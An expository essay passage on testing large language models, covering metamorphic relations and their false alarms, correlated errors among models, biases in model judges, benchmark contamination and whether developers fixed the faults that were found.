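Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. They tested 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two people or things are related. The models' outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of 561,267 tests.

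One relation requires the answer to stay the same when a word is misspelled. Suppose a model answers "Santiago" to "What is the capital of Chile?" but "Valparaíso" when "capital" is misspelled as "captial". A reader can still understand the question, so this is a true violation. In one of Cho and colleagues' own tests, "capital" became "apitpul". If the model then replies that it doesn't understand, the test reports a violation, even though the altered question is at fault. Comparing the answers can also cause false alarms. The researchers used a smaller language model to score how similar two answers were, and treated scores below 0.8 as a difference. If "Santiago" and "It's Santiago de Chile" scored 0.7, the test would wrongly report an error.

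Three of the researchers divided up a sample of 967 violations (937 elsewhere in the paper) and judged 62% of them to be real errors. The other 38% were mostly due to bad alterations. The sample contained equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the rate among all violations may differ. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in the study, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

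The relations differed greatly in how often the models violated them:

| Change to the input | Expected answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Misspelled word | Same | 20% |
| Antonym in place of a word | Different | 27% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relation | Opposite | 80% |

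The first row is a control. Sending the same input twice produced a violation in 10% of tests, because the answers varied or the comparison was faulty. Changing the capitalisation also produced violations in 10% of tests, so this result doesn't show that capital letters confuse the models. Paraphrases produced violations in 17% of tests, and perhaps seven points of that come from the new wording. These comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks differs between rows.

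Cho and colleagues concluded that random variation is not a major concern. They repeated all 99,099 failed tests, and 62% failed in at least six of ten runs. But repetition doesn't filter out false alarms. Tests that failed because of a bad alteration did so in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real errors, because the garbled question is the same in every run.

They also compared the relations with the data sets' labels. In about 37% of the tests, the model's original answer disagreed with its label. The relations missed most of these cases (27% of all tests), often because the model gave a similar wrong answer to the altered input. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the model violated the relation. The researchers count these as faults that labels miss, but some must be false alarms. Also, where an alteration preserves the right answer, a tester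 could have checked the second answer against the same label.

To reduce the ambiguity, *LGMT* (2026) derives relations from formal logic, so that two versions of an argument must both be valid or both invalid. For example, "all birds can fly" can become "nothing that cannot fly is a bird". Developers also use automated prompt mutation to test whether models follow their safety rules.

### Comparing different models

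A tester can also give the same input to several models and investigate any disagreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system for translating program code in which a second model, tried only to save money, disagreed with the first on one unit. The disagreement exposed the first wrong translation that the system had accepted without warning.

Disagreement between models can also reveal problems in the rules they are meant to follow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. Scenarios that produced strong disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead to frequent violations by all five models, and analysing these scenarios showed that some rules conflict. Developers can resolve such conflicts by rewriting the rules, which is much easier than fixing a contradiction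 in a model's weights.

Language models often make the same mistakes, which weakens agreement between them as evidence that an answer is right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

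Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted, so no vote among these models could get those problems right. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and even a few mistakes would matter with only 17 cases.

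If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when each picked the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but ρ averaged 0.56. For two such models with error rates of 8%, the formula gives 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736 ≈ 0.048, so both would be wrong on 4.8% of the pairs. That is over seven times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured a factor of 7.7.

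With only two responses to choose from, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They would agree on about 93.5% of the pairs, and their agreement would lower the risk of error from 8% to about 5%. If their errors were independent, it would lower the risk to 0.75%. Models developed separately can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with students' programs.

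Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from different companies as between models from the same company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied classifiers to the models' internal activations. Pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

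Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labels by asking both models about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose that in 100 such pairs both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The tester can be sure of six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look correct.

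### Models as judges

Many testers now ask a language model whether another model's answer is right. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the rules of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% and 91.5% of responses. But they agreed with each other on 96.3% of a larger set. If the same rates hold for both sets, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 9.2% of responses, and Claude made the same mistake on at least 5.5% of responses. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models diagnosed students' difficulties in mathematics. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 between models but 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the human reference.

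A single accuracy figure can also hide a bias in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on legal answers with human ones:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but it rejected 15% of the correct ones and accepted only 3% of the incorrect ones. A model that people scored at 72% would score 62.1% with this judge. This bias matters less when comparing two models if it affects both equally, but it may affect one more than the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

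A model judge that works on human writing may not work on model writing. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer of German legal solutions. It passed the test for solutions written by people but failed for those written by models. This result is tentative because the test used only one expert's grades as the reference.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences are related, using items that 100 people had labelled. The judges disagreed with the majority label on 28% to 36% of the items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The usual formula for correlated votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2, so the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Its unanimous verdicts matched the majority label 90.9% of the time. People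 had disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

### Cost, contamination and fixes

Relations save money mainly on new inputs, because public benchmarks already have labels. LLMORPH needs only two or three model calls per original input, but someone has to check the violations. At Cho and colleagues' average rates, 1,000 inputs under one relation would produce about 180 violations, and checking them by hand would confirm roughly 110 errors. Labelling all 1,000 inputs would reveal about 370 answers that disagree with the labels, though some of those would be valid alternatives. Relations therefore yield more errors per human check but fewer in total.

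Published benchmarks can also end up in training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Altering the questions only partly solves this. Cho and colleagues used inputs from well-known public data sets and noticed that models sometimes answered badly garbled versions suspiciously well. They did not consider this serious, since the tests still found errors. But a model that has memorised an answer can pass every test that requires the answer to stay the same. CheckList's templates reduce the problem by producing new sentences, and relations that require the answer to change also help.

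There is some evidence that developers acted on the results. The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, thought of about 30 tests and implemented about 20. Although the team already used public and in-house benchmarks, it found many previously unknown bugs and planned to fix them in the next version. In machine translation, He and colleagues noticed that some of the errors they had published in July 2019 later disappeared, but ordinary updates, rather than their report, could be the reason.

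Cho and colleagues measured violations but did not follow up on fixes. Terragni notes that the cause of a violation may lie in billions of weights trained on data the developer has never seen. He suggests rerunning the same relations whenever the model or the prompt changes and checking whether the violation rate rises. A steady rate of false alarms would have little effect on that comparison.
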